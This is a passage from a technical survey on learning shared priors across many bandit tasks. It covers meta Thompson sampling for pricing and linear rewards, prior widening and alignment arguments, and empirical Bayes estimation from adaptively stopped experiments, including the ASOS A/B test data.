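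With features, the seller forms the vector $z=(x,px)$ in each round, adds up the matrices $zz^\top$, and keeps exploring until the smallest eigenvalue of the sum reaches a preset level. This eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about the least well-estimated combination of parameters. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with $N$ and $T$.

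The seller also sets aside whole products for exploration. For these, the seller runs Thompson sampling from a very wide prior that doesn't depend on any estimate. The regret is of order $d^2\sqrt T$ per product, ignoring logarithms, and does not improve with experience. After enough of these products, the seller fits each product's parameters by least squares, averages the results to estimate $m_*$, and starts the next product from the estimated prior.

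If the covariance $\Sigma_*$ is known, on the order of $d$ exploratory products are enough. Not knowing the mean then adds regret of order $d^2\sqrt{NT}+d^3\sqrt T$ over all $N$ products. An unknown covariance requires far more exploratory products, partly because of the problem itself and partly because of the proof.

### Why the seller widens the estimated covariance

The least-squares estimates vary more than the true parameters because each estimate contains noise. Suppose a coefficient has a true variance of 0.2 between products, and the seller estimates each product's coefficient from the exploratory rounds with a noise variance of 0.25. The estimates then have a variance of 0.45, so the seller must subtract 0.25 to estimate the true variance. With 20 products, the result has a standard error of about 0.15. It has about a 6% chance of being negative, and it can easily be positive but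 much too small.

If the estimate is too small, the prior is too narrow, and the seller may ignore good prices for an entire product. Bastani and colleagues therefore add an upper bound on the estimation error to every variance:

$$\hat\Sigma^{w}_n=\hat\Sigma_n+s_n I,\qquad s_n\ \text{of order}\ \sqrt{d\log(N^2T)/n}.$$

With high probability, the widened prior is at least as wide as the true one in every direction. The widening term $s_n$ shrinks as products accumulate, so the prior becomes more informative.

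A prior that is wider than necessary adds relatively little regret. In the bound from *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, the prior's spread adds regret only once, during initial exploration. In an earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür (2020), the spread multiplied $\sqrt T$, so the penalty for a wide prior kept growing throughout the task. Both bounds assume a correct prior, so they don't strictly cover one that the seller has widened on purpose.

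### Aligning two learners' beliefs

The proof by Bastani and colleagues compares two sellers pricing the same product, one with the true prior and one with an estimate of it. It lets the noise differ between the sellers during the exploratory rounds so that they hold the same belief by the end of those rounds, a technique the paper calls *prior alignment*. Simchowitz and colleagues, in proving their $T^2$ bound, instead give both learners the same rewards and examine how long they act alike.

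For example, suppose there is one unknown parameter, the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and each learner observes the same action four times. The posterior mean is then the sum of the prior mean and the four rewards, divided by five. If the estimated prior mean is 0.1 too high, the two posterior means coincide whenever the informed learner's noise terms add up to 0.1 more than the other's. The posterior variances are always equal because they don't depend on the rewards. When the means coincide, both learners therefore have the same beliefs and lose the same amount on average from the fifth round on.

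The sum of four noise terms has a standard deviation of 2, so a shift of 0.1 is a twentieth of a standard deviation. If the sum is within two standard deviations of zero, the shift changes its probability density by a factor of at most 1.11. Each history of the misinformed learner therefore corresponds to an almost equally likely history of the informed learner that leads to the same belief. Apart from rare cases of extreme noise, the misinformed learner's regret after exploration is at most 11% higher than the informed learner's. The full proof allows a wider range of noise, so the excluded cases have probability of order $1/T$ and add little to the expected regret, even if regret is maximal in every round.

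The number of later rounds does not affect the factor, because the error causes loss once, during exploration. The loss also vanishes as the estimated mean approaches the true one. Russo and Van Roy's bound on the effect of a wrong prior gives no guarantee here, since the ratio of two normal densities with equal variances and different means is unbounded.

A narrow prior makes alignment much harder. If the prior variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the same error of 0.1 in the mean requires the noise to shift by 10, or five standard deviations, and the factor rises from 1.11 to about six billion. The guarantees therefore rely on a known positive lower bound on the prior's variance in every direction, and their constants get worse quickly as that bound approaches zero.

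An error in the covariance defeats this version of the argument. The posterior covariance depends on which prices the seller charged but not on how much customers bought, so no adjustment to the noise can correct it. Bastani and colleagues align the means and then bound the effect of the remaining difference round by round. Widening keeps the ratios in this bound from becoming too large. The cost of not knowing the prior is then of order

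$$\min\big\{d^2N\sqrt T,\ d^4\sqrt N\,T^{3/2}\big\}.$$

The first expression is the regret from using the very wide prior for every product. The second takes over only after order $d^4T^2$ products.

### Simulated products and auto loans

Bastani and colleagues simulated 700 products with 300 rounds and five features each, first with a known covariance. After the exploratory products, the learner that estimated the prior mean did almost as well as one that knew the prior. Over all 700 products, Thompson sampling with the very wide prior had 48% more regret than the learner that knew the prior and 39% more than the one that estimated the mean, so having to estimate the mean raised total regret by about 6%.

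They also tried drawing a prior mean at random before each product, much as MetaTS does. This beat the very wide prior but did worse than the plain average once there were many products, because the random draws caused unnecessary exploration.

When the covariance was unknown, the version without widening did much worse than the widened version on the first products after exploration, when the covariance estimate was least reliable. On later products, its regret per product came close to that of the widened version.

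The test on real data used 208,085 applications to a large American online lender from 2002 to 2004. Bastani and colleagues treated each combination of state, loan length and type of car purchase as a separate product, which gave 589 products averaging about 350 applications each. The features were the applicant's credit score, the size of the loan, the prime rate and a competitor's rate. The price was the present value of the borrower's future payments, and demand was 1 if the applicant accepted the offer and 0 otherwise.

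To construct an informed learner, they estimated each product's demand parameters from the entire dataset and fitted a normal prior to the estimates. This learner had much lower regret than all the others, so the products had something useful in common even if the true prior was not normal. The method with the estimated and widened prior had the next lowest regret, ahead of the version without widening, Thompson sampling with the very wide prior, and an earlier pricing algorithm by Ban and Keskin that treats all the loans as one product with many features. The widened method's extra regret over the informed learner grew more slowly than the number of products.

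The loan data are a more demanding test than the simulations because applicants answered yes or no, while the model assumed linear demand. But they can't fully replace a field experiment, because each applicant responded only to the price the lender offered, and evaluating any other price requires a model of how that applicant would have responded. The test also ran the products one after another, whereas a real lender receives applications for all of them at once. Bastani and colleagues suggest handling this by estimating the prior only from the exploratory rounds, whose data are available long before a product's sales end.

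### Estimating mean and covariance when rewards are linear

Peleg and colleagues study a more general problem and obtain a much better bound when the covariance is unknown. Each action is a vector $A\in\mathbb R^d$ of length at most $a$, and its reward is $r=A^\top\theta_n+\text{noise}$. Pricing almost fits this form, but the seller observes demand and earns price times demand. The method works with any algorithm that takes a normal prior as input, such as Thompson sampling or information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's expected loss against the information it provides.

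The algorithm explores on two levels, as the pricing algorithm does:

1. In each of the first $N_0$ tasks, take $\tau$ random actions, then run an algorithm whose guarantee doesn't depend on the prior.
2. After every task, estimate its parameters by least squares from the $\tau$ random rounds.
3. Before each task after the first $N_0$, compute the prior mean and covariance from all earlier estimates, and widen the covariance.
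4. Take $\tau$ random actions in the new task, then run the chosen algorithm, starting from the estimated prior and using all the rewards in the task so far.

The estimate for task $j$ is

$$\hat\theta_j=V_j^{-1}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}A_{j,t}\,r_{j,t},\qquad V_j=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}A_{j,t}A_{j,t}^\top.$$

The matrix $V_j$ measures how thoroughly the random actions explored each direction. Before task $n$, the estimated prior mean and covariance are

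$$\hat m_n=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\hat\theta_j,$$

$$\hat\Sigma_n=\frac1{n-2}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}(\hat\theta_j-\hat m_n)(\hat\theta_j-\hat m_n)^\top-\frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}V_j^{-1}.$$

The last term removes the estimation noise, as in the subtraction of 0.25 from 0.45 above. The final step widens the result:

$$\hat\Sigma^{w}_n=\hat\Sigma_n+c_w\sqrt{\frac{5d+2\ln(dnT)}{n-1}}\;I.$$

The constant $c_w$ depends on the noise, on how evenly the random actions cover the directions, and on a known upper bound on the prior variances.

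The number of random rounds $\tau$ is of order $d$, up to a logarithmic factor, because the learner needs at least one observation in every direction. Only these rounds are used to estimate the prior, because the algorithm chooses later actions in response to earlier rewards, which biases the least-squares estimates. Bastani and colleagues also estimate the covariance from only the random rounds, but they use all the rounds to estimate the mean.

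### Within one task, a close enough prior costs a constant factor

Let $\hat P$ be the estimated prior, and let $B_{>\tau}(P_*)$ be the Bayes regret after round $\tau$ of a learner who knows the true prior and takes the same number of random actions first. Suppose the errors in the estimated mean and covariance are at most $e_m$ and $e_\Sigma$, and the estimated covariance is at least as wide as the true one in every direction. The first theorem of Peleg and colleagues then gives

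$$\underbrace{B_T(\hat P)-B_T(P_*)}_{\text{cost of not knowing the prior}}\le k_1\,B_{>\tau}(P_*)+\frac{c\,\delta}{\sqrt d},\qquad k_1\ \text{of order}\ e_m+\tau e_\Sigma,$$

up to logarithms. The last term covers the small probability, at most $9\delta/(dT)$, that the estimates or the exploration are worse than assumed.

A wrong prior raises regret by at most a fixed proportion if it is close enough to the true one. The permitted error is of constant order for the mean and of order $1/d$ for the covariance. Apart from logarithmic factors, neither limit shrinks as the task gets longer. The $T^2$ bound, in contrast, is informative only if the total variation error is below $1/(2T)$.

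The improvement over the pricing analysis comes from aligning the covariances as well as the means. Noise can't change a posterior covariance, but different actions can. After $\tau$ rounds, the inverse of the posterior covariance is the inverse of the prior covariance plus $V/\sigma^2$, where $V$ is the matrix of the task's random actions. The two learners' covariances therefore coincide if the informed learner's random actions produce the matrix

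$$V-\sigma^2\big(\Sigma_*^{-1}-\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big).$$

If the estimated covariance is wider than the true one, the informed learner starts out more certain than the misinformed learner and needs less exploration to reach the same precision (the inverse of variance). In one dimension, suppose the true variance is 1, the assumed variance is 1.25 and the noise variance is 1. If the misinformed learner takes four random actions whose squares add up to 4, its precision rises from 0.8 to 4.8. The informed learner starts at 1, so it needs squares that add up to only 3.8, which it can get by shortening each of the four actions by about 2.5%.

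Peleg and colleagues assume that shorter random actions are at least as likely as longer ones, or that the actions follow a normal distribution cut off at length $a$. Under either assumption, the shortened actions are permitted and at least as likely as the originals. Shortening the actions confines them to a smaller volume, which raises the regret bound by at most 11% in this example. The proof relies on widening the estimated covariance because, if it were narrower than the true one, the informed learner would need longer actions, some of which might not exist.

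Once the covariances agree, the noise can align the means as before. Both learners then have the same posterior at the end of exploration and behave alike in the remaining rounds. In the pricing proof, only the means agree at the end of exploration. Peleg and colleagues note that even the means diverge afterwards, because learners with different covariances update differently on the same reward. Bounding that difference round by round gives the extra factor of $T$ in the pricing bound.

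### The cost over many tasks

As the tasks accumulate, the errors in the estimated prior shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The factor $k_1$ in task $n$ is then of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over $N$ tasks is about $2\sqrt N$. This leads to the second theorem:

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\big[B_T(\hat P_n)-B_T(P_*)\big]\le k_2\sqrt N\,B_{>\tau}(P_*)+N_0R_0,$$

where $k_2$ is of order $d^{3/2}$, $N_0$ is of order $d^3$, and $R_0$ is the regret in one exploratory task. With regret of order $d\sqrt T$ in a single task, the total cost of not knowing the prior is of order $d^{5/2}\sqrt{NT}$. Per task this is $d^{5/2}\sqrt{T/N}$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

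The next table compares the guarantees, without constants and logarithms:

| Problem | Unknown part of the prior | Cost of not knowing the prior | Tasks before the bound takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Mean | $d^2\sqrt{NT}$ | $d$ |
| Pricing | Mean and covariance | $d^4\sqrt N\,T^{3/2}$ | $d^4T^2$ |
| Linear rewards | Mean and covariance | $d^{5/2}\sqrt{NT}$ | $d^3$ |

For $d=5$ and $T=200$, the pricing bound with an unknown covariance takes effect after 25 million tasks and the linear bound after 125. This comparison slightly favors the linear bound, because $d$ in the pricing bound counts features, and each feature has two parameters. With ten parameters, the linear bound would take effect after 1,000 tasks, still far fewer than 25 million.

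The constants make both figures too large to use in practice. In the problem that Peleg and colleagues simulated, which also has $d=5$ and $T=200$, their formula for $\tau$ gives about 1,500 random rounds at the start of each 200-round task. Their formula for $N_0$ gives about $10^{23}$ tasks instead of 125. In the pricing simulation, the corresponding requirement contains a constant above two billion. The theorems therefore indicate how the loss grows with $d$, $N$ and $T$, but they don't give a usable schedule for exploration.

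Another limitation is that the informed learner in these comparisons must also take the random actions, although a learner who knew the prior would have no reason to. The regret from these actions therefore cancels out of the extra regret from not knowing the prior, but it still adds order $d$ per task to total Bayes regret, however many tasks there have been. The gap between this informed learner and one free to skip the random actions is largest when tasks barely vary, because knowing the prior then almost solves each new task in advance and nearly all of the remaining regret comes from the forced exploration.

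*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) uses both alignment and widening for tasks in which actions also change the state of the environment.

### Why the lower bound of order T² does not apply

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a problem in which using a prior with total variation error $\varepsilon$ loses reward of order $T^2\varepsilon$. This is consistent with the linear theorem's bound, which grows only with $\sqrt T$, because the construction violates several of that theorem's conditions.

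Rewards in that construction have no noise, so the two learners cannot reach the same belief by receiving different noise. The wrong prior also rules out the real possibility that the special action, which reveals the good action, is itself the best. A normal prior with positive variance in every direction does not rule out any possibility.

The linear theorem also requires a short exploratory phase that covers every direction. If each action in the construction has its own parameter, $d$ equals the number of actions, which is much larger than $T$, so the task is too short to try every action even once. With five parameters and 200 rounds, the learner has time to explore every direction and can get the information any one action provides from other actions.

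Peleg and colleagues knew of no other lower bound on the reward lost to a wrong prior, so it is unclear whether $d^{5/2}\sqrt{NT}$ is the best possible rate in the linear problem.

### A simulation with 10,000 tasks

Peleg and colleagues tested their method with Thompson sampling on 10,000 tasks of 200 rounds and averaged the results over ten runs. Each task had five parameters, drawn from a normal prior with means of 2, variances of 1 and correlations of 0.8. In every round the learner chose among 20 new random actions of length at most 0.25, and the noise variance was 1.

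Three learners with fixed priors served as baselines. The first knew the true prior. The second knew the true mean but assumed a variance of 4.2 for each parameter and no correlations. The third used the same covariance as the second but set the means to zero. The true variance is 4.2 in the direction in which all five parameters rise together, but only 0.2 in the four directions perpendicular to it, where the assumed variance is 21 times the true value.

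For the learning versions, Peleg and colleagues replaced the theoretical settings with practical ones. They used 125 exploratory tasks, much less widening, and a random phase that ended once the data contained a small amount of information in every direction. One version estimated the prior from the random rounds alone, as the theory requires. Another kept the random rounds but used data from all 200 rounds. The third also used all the data but dropped the random phase at the start of each task, exploring at the end only if the data still lacked information in some direction.

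All three learning versions had less regret than the learner with zero means. Some matched or beat the learner that knew the true mean, although they had to estimate it. Learning the covariance can therefore reduce regret more than knowing the mean does. Algorithms that assume a covariance, such as MetaTS and AdaTS, could miss this gain if they assume the wrong one.

Using all the data biased the estimated mean. Of the three versions, only the one that used just the random rounds gave an estimate that approached the true mean. Even so, the version that used all the data and kept the random rounds had lower regret than the version that followed the theory.

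Peleg and colleagues attribute this to the covariance, which the theoretical version learned more slowly from its few observations. When the random phase ended, the variance of a least-squares estimate could still be as high as 33 in the least explored direction, compared with true variances between 0.2 and 4.2. Subtracting that much noise leaves the covariance estimate very uncertain, even after thousands of tasks.

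Different amounts of widening probably contributed too. The constant $c_w$ was 10 for the theoretical version and 1 for the other two. After 10,000 tasks, the theoretical version was still adding about 0.76 to the variance in every direction, so in the four narrow directions its prior was almost five times too wide even if the covariance estimate was perfect. The versions with all the data were adding only 0.08. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of less widening. (With the constant from the theorem, the addition would have been about 185.)

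The theorem for a single task helps explain why the bias raised regret so little. A moderate error in the mean raises regret by a limited proportion, and the rewards within the task gradually correct the error. But a bias that never fades raises regret in every task, so the total regret it adds grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$. With enough tasks, the version with an unbiased prior should have lower total regret than the one that takes the same random actions but uses all the data.

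It might never overtake the version without the initial random phase, which had the lowest regret of the three, because its random actions add regret in every task. Peleg and colleagues leave open the theoretical justification for dropping those actions.

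## Retail experiments: estimating the prior from adaptively collected data

Peleg and colleagues estimated the prior only from rounds with random actions, because averages are biased when an algorithm reacts to earlier rewards. This discards most of the data. It is also impossible for an analyst who has the records of finished experiments but doesn't know how earlier results influenced them. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, show that the bias invalidates some ways of estimating a prior but doesn't affect another. They apply the unaffected method to 61 experiments at the online fashion retailer ASOS.

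Both kinds of method belong to empirical Bayes, which began with Herbert Robbins's work in the 1950s. Efron (2014), in *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation*, counts it among the few big surprises in statistics that a set of parallel experiments carries its own prior. Robbins's best-known formula is for counts. Suppose each product sells a Poisson-distributed number of units per week, at its own unknown rate. If $f(x)$ is the fraction of products that sell $x$ units, the expected rate of a product that sold $x$ is

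$$(x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)}.$$

If 200 products sold two units each and 100 sold three each, the estimate for those that sold two is $3\times100/200=1.5$. With this formula, we can calculate the posterior mean without working out the prior.

Efron calls this approach *f-modelling*, after the distribution $f$ of the observations. The alternative, *g-modelling*, estimates the prior itself (Efron's $g$) and then applies Bayes' rule. F-modelling can be fragile even without adaptive sampling. If the best-selling product sold 12 units, Robbins's formula estimates its rate as zero because no product sold 13. Shen and Wu (2022), in *Empirical Bayes estimation*, explain theoretically why g-modelling does better when such outliers are common. The estimates from g-modelling are always Bayes estimates for some prior, as *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) points out, so they can't be erratic in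 this way.

### Why the averages mislead

An action has a true mean of 0 and pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. An experimenter tries it once, and tries it again only if the first reward was +1. Half the time the record consists of a single −1. In the other half, the second reward makes the average either 1 or 0, which is 0.5 on average. The sample mean therefore averages

$$\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(0.5)=-0.25.$$

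When a rule chooses actions by their past rewards, the average reward recorded for an action tends to be too low. An action that starts with unusually high rewards tends to be chosen again, and later rewards bring its average back down, but one that starts with unusually low rewards may not be chosen often enough for its average to recover. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this bias occurs under any rule that favours actions with higher averages, provided that the rewards of an action the rule passes over don't affect which of the others it chooses. The proof covers the greedy rule and upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, and the paper extends the result to Thompson sampling. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) simulated three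 actions over 200 rounds and found that the averages of all three were too low under both Thompson sampling and UCB.

The bias can be large in short tasks. Nie and colleagues simulated two actions with means of 1 and 0.75. After 16 rounds, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.32, depending on the algorithm, which is at least as large in magnitude as the difference between the two means.

A test that stops as soon as a change looks good has the opposite bias. If the experimenter in the example stops after +1 and samples again after −1, the sample mean is +0.25 on average.

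The usual corrections help little when only the finished records are available. Nie and colleagues tried setting aside half of the observations for estimation. This removes the bias, but it raised the mean squared error by 1% to 35% in their short tasks. Weighting each reward by the inverse of the probability of the choice that produced it also removes the bias, but it more than doubled the error. Their own correction reduced both bias and error, but it requires knowing the algorithm and adding noise to its choices while it runs.

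### The stopping rule drops out of the likelihood

Let $\theta$ now be the probability that the action gives a reward of +1, and suppose that after a +1 the experimenter continues with probability $q$. The record "+1, +1" then has probability $\theta\times q\times\theta$. The experimenter doesn't know $\theta$, so $q$ can depend on the rewards so far but not on $\theta$. Since $q$ is the same for every candidate $\theta$, it cancels in Bayes' rule.

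The same holds for normal rewards. Let task $n$ end after $T_n$ observations with sample mean $\bar x_n$, and let $s_n^2=\sigma^2/T_n$. The probability density of the whole record $D_n$ is then

$$p(D_n\mid\theta_n)=c(D_n)\,\frac1{s_n}\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\bar x_n-\theta_n}{s_n}\Big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The factor $c(D_n)$ contains the probabilities of all the decisions to continue or stop, along with the scatter of the rewards around their own mean. None of this depends on $\theta_n$.

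To judge a candidate prior $P$, g-modelling averages this density over $P$ and multiplies the results for all $N$ tasks. This gives the marginal likelihood

$$L(P)=\Big[\prod_{n=1}^N c(D_n)\Big]\prod_{n=1}^N\int\frac1{s_n}\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\bar x_n-\theta}{s_n}\Big)\,dP(\theta).$$

The bracket is the same for every candidate prior, so the analyst can ignore it and choose the prior that maximizes the rest, which is the textbook formula for experiments whose sample sizes were fixed in advance. An analyst who wrongly assumes fixed sample sizes therefore chooses the same prior as one who knows every stopping rule.

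MetaTS relies on the same cancellation when it updates its distribution over priors. Adusumilli and colleagues show that the cancellation also protects a single estimate of the prior made without a hyperprior.

The cancellation also works if data from one experiment influence how long another runs. It fails if the decision to stop reflects information about $\theta_n$ that is missing from the recorded data. For example, if a manager ends a test because customers complained by phone, the early end is evidence about the change. For the same reason, the method can correct for researchers who keep collecting data until a result is significant, but not for those who hide some of the data.

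Maximum likelihood can also recover the prior only if different priors imply different distributions of data. With rewards of 0 or 1, a fixed number of trials per task reveals only some features of the prior, however many tasks there are. This limit disappears when rewards have normal noise of known variance. Two priors that then give the same density of sample means over even one interval give the same density everywhere, so they must be the same prior. Adusumilli and colleagues use this to prove that adaptively collected data determine the prior completely as the number of tasks grows.

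The tasks don't have to be separate experiments. Adusumilli and colleagues cite an advertising system with 5,910 possible advertisements, each of which could count as a draw from a common prior.

### Posteriors must average to the prior

Adusumilli and colleagues also explain g-modelling as matching averages. Under the correct prior, the average of the posteriors equals the prior, whatever the rule for ending an experiment.

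Suppose the probability of +1 varies between actions according to the uniform prior, which has a mean of 1/2. The experimenter again makes a second trial only after a +1:

| Record | Probability | Fraction of +1s | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| +1, −1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +1, +1 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Average over records | | 5/12 | 1/2 |

The raw fractions average 5/12, which is too low, while the posterior means average exactly 1/2. Bayes' rule moves the estimate further towards 1/2 after a single failure than after two successes, and this offsets the bias.

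An analyst can therefore look for a prior that equals the average of the posteriors it produces. For a normal prior with mean 0 and unknown variance $v$, the estimate satisfies

$$\hat v=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left[\Big(\frac{\hat v\,\bar x_n}{\hat v+s_n^2}\Big)^2+\frac{\hat v\,s_n^2}{\hat v+s_n^2}\right].$$

Each term in the sum is a squared posterior mean plus a posterior variance, which together equal the average of $\theta_n^2$ under that posterior. If the analyst allows any prior, the maximum likelihood prior equals the average of the $N$ posteriors. A prior with all its weight on one value always satisfies this condition too, because data never change it, so the analyst needs the likelihood to choose between the solutions.

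### Why f-modelling fails

For normal observations, f-modelling uses Tweedie's formula, which expresses the posterior mean as a correction to the sample mean:

$$\mathbb E[\theta_n\mid D_n]=\bar x_n+s_n^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x)\Big|_{x=\bar x_n}.$$

Here $f$ is the density that the sample means would have if $T_n$ were fixed. When sample sizes are fixed, the analyst can estimate $f$ by smoothing a histogram of the observed means. Adaptive stopping changes the histogram's shape by making some sample means more common and others rarer, so both its slope and the correction are wrong.

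The resulting error can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose every true effect is 0, the noise variance is 1, and the experimenter makes a second observation only if the first is extremely close to 0, because the result is then undecided. The mean of the two observations is practically half of the second one, so its variance is 1/4. With a fixed sample size of two it would be 1/2. For a normal density with variance 1/4, the slope of $\ln f$ is $-4x$, and Tweedie's formula gives

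$$\bar x_n+\tfrac12(-4\bar x_n)=-\bar x_n.$$

An experiment that averaged 0.4 gets an estimate of −0.4, but the correct estimate is 0. The formula is still valid. With the density for fixed sample sizes, the slope is $-2x$ and the estimate is 0, but the histogram no longer matches that density.

A third approach, Chen's CLOSE method, lets the prior for each experiment's parameter depend on the experiment's precision. That is sensible if the experimenter chose the sample size beforehand. Under adaptive stopping, the sample size depends on the rewards, so CLOSE counts some of the evidence twice. Adusumilli and colleagues expect CLOSE to pull the estimates too little towards the prior.

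### Simulated experiments

Adusumilli and colleagues simulated experiments of at most 50 observations in which Thompson sampling or UCB chose between one unknown action and a known alternative. The noise variance was 1. In one set, the action's mean came from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.25. In the other, it was −1 or 3 with equal probability. The next table gives the mean squared error of the estimated means under Thompson sampling, averaged over 500 repetitions:

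| Method | Normal prior, 100 experiments | Normal prior, 5,000 experiments | Two-point prior, 100 experiments | Two-point prior, 5,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prior known | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| g-modelling, normal prior | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| g-modelling, any prior | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.0004 |
| Normal prior fitted to the sample means | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
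| Raw sample means | 0.174 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.205 |

With 100 experiments, allowing any prior is slightly worse than assuming a normal one when the true prior is normal, and about nine times better when it is the two-point prior. Results for UCB were similar.

The fourth method estimates the prior mean as the average of the sample means, and the prior variance as their variance minus the average noise variance, much as Peleg and colleagues did with their random rounds. On adaptive data, these estimates don't converge to the true values. With 5,000 experiments and the normal prior, both were still off by about 0.13, and the true variance was 0.25. Both versions of g-modelling had errors of around 0.01. The simulations don't include Tweedie's formula with a smoothed histogram, so they show the failure of f-modelling only indirectly.

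### How close the estimates come to those of an informed analyst

The theory measures the extra mean squared error compared with an analyst who knows the true prior. Papers on empirical Bayes call this regret, but it involves no lost rewards. For a normal prior with mean 0, let $\gamma=1/v$ be its precision, and suppose the analyst estimates each effect with a prior fitted to all the *other* experiments. If the experiments are independent, then

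$$\frac{\text{extra error with the estimated prior}}{\text{extra error of the raw sample means}}\le\max_n\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\hat\gamma_{-n}-\gamma}{\gamma}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat\gamma_{-n}$ is the estimate without experiment $n$. If the estimated precision is typically within 10% of the truth, the extra error is about 1% of that of the raw means. The bound holds for every stopping rule, and its right-hand side normally shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

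If the prior can have any shape, the extra error is at most of order

$$\ln N\left(\frac{(\ln N)^2}{N}\right)^{1-1/m},$$

where $m\ge2$ describes how smoothly the probability of each record varies with its sample mean. For a simple trial with two stages, Adusumilli and colleagues verify the assumptions for every $m$, so the rate can come close to $1/N$, although the constants may grow with $m$. With $m=2$ the bound is $(\ln N)^2/\sqrt N$, which is still about 1 for 5,000 experiments even without its constant. The simulations are therefore better evidence for realistic numbers of experiments.

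### What the ASOS experiments suggest

In an online experiment, or A/B test, a website shows a changed page to some visitors and the current page to others. *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments* (Liu, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) released the records of 78 such experiments at ASOS, with results for every day or every 12 hours. Adusumilli and colleagues left out 17 experiments that tested several changes at once. In the remaining 61, each change is a task and $\theta_n$ is its effect on a yes-or-no outcome. Typical effects were around 0.001, with sample sizes of around 100,000. With samples this large, the normal likelihood is a good approximation even though the outcomes aren't normal.

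*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) recommends learning the prior from past experiments to keep the experimenters' biases out of it. Liu and colleagues did this by using the variance of the observed effects as the prior variance. That overstates the variance of the true effects because the observed effects also contain noise.

The unrestricted g-modelling estimate of the prior puts most of its weight near zero, but gives each of the four largest effects its own point mass. Adusumilli and colleagues read this as a sign of thick tails, meaning that large effects are more common than under a normal distribution. A normal prior has to be wide to accommodate the four large effects, so it hardly changes the small ones. The unrestricted prior pulls the small effects towards zero and leaves the four large ones almost unchanged. It also sharply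 reduces two other large effects, which had extremely high variances, and so changes their rank among the experiments.

The shape of the tail affects how a company should experiment. In 2020, Azevedo and colleagues also found thick tails in experiments with fixed sample sizes, and concluded that companies should run more experiments with fewer visitors each. If a few ideas have very large effects, a small test is enough to find them, and a company gains more from testing many ideas than from measuring each one precisely.

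Sixty-one experiments give little information about how thick the tail is. Four out of 61 is 6.6%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of such effects runs from about 2% to 16%. Maximum likelihood readily gives an outlier its own point in the estimated prior, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the tail is smooth and thick or there are just a few exceptional cases. The theorem for unrestricted priors also assumes a known limit on the size of effects, although Adusumilli and colleagues say that a condition on the tails could replace this assumption.

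These experiments may not have stopped adaptively. Adusumilli and colleagues write that ASOS used a proprietary stopping rule, and they see evidence that the experiments with the largest effects stopped earlier. Liu and colleagues, some of whom worked at ASOS, state that the data come from experiments "without early stopping". The g-modelling estimate is valid either way. But if Liu and colleagues are right, the ASOS data don't test whether the method is robust to adaptive stopping, and the only empirical evidence that it is comes from the simulations. Liu and colleagues also warn that the published results are not representative of experimentation at ASOS as a whole.

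### Is it necessary to discard adaptive data?

An algorithm can estimate the prior without discarding the rounds in which it reacted to earlier rewards. The learners of Peleg and colleagues that used all their data had biased estimates of the prior mean because they gave the least-squares estimate from every task equal weight. Maximum marginal likelihood instead weights each estimate according to how much data it is based on. The algebra is the same with $d$ parameters, but the guarantees from Adusumilli and colleagues cover only one parameter per task, and fitting an unrestricted prior becomes much harder in higher dimensions.

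The random rounds also provide information in every direction, and Peleg and colleagues use them in their proof to align two learners' beliefs. Removing the bias accomplishes neither of these. Adusumilli and colleagues avoid the problem of untried actions by assuming that each sample size is at least a fixed fraction of the average.

Their theorem for unrestricted priors also requires independent experiments. The experiments are not independent when a decision-maker starts each task from a prior estimated on earlier tasks, because early rewards then influence the data collected in later tasks. The stopping and sampling rules still cancel from the likelihood, but the theorem no longer gives a rate.

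The result concerns estimates made after the experiments, so it doesn't bound the reward lost during them. It does apply to deciding afterward which changes to keep. If a retailer keeps every change with a positive estimated effect, its average loss compared with an analyst who knows the prior is at most the square root of the extra mean squared error. In the simulation with 100 experiments and a normal prior, the extra error was about 0.0012, so the loss would be at most 0.035 per change, while effects typically varied by 0.5.

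### Estimating the prior while acting

Jiang and Zhu apply empirical Bayes during the tasks instead of after them. In their problem, $N$ tasks run at the same time, and each new customer arrives at one of them with a list of $d$ features. Action $k$ has a separate parameter vector in each task, drawn from a normal prior $\mathcal N(m_k,\Sigma_k)$ that all the tasks share. For example, a film may appeal to most users, but to different degrees.

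After every round, the algorithm updates its estimates for the chosen action as follows:

1. Estimate the shared mean $m_k$ from the rewards in all the tasks.
2. Combine it with each task's own rewards to get a posterior for that task.
3. Fit the parameters of each task separately by least squares, compute the covariance of these fits across tasks, and set its small entries to zero. The result is the new estimate of $\Sigma_k$.

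One version, EBMTS, then chooses actions by Thompson sampling, and the other, EBMUCB, by a UCB rule.

The third step uses adaptively collected data in the way that Adusumilli and colleagues warn against. Adaptive sampling biases the least-squares fits, and Jiang and Zhu don't subtract the noise in them. As a result, rarely chosen actions can appear to vary between tasks much more than they do. A prior that is too wide usually does limited harm, and the noise shrinks as each task collects more data. Maximizing the marginal likelihood would avoid both problems but take more computation.

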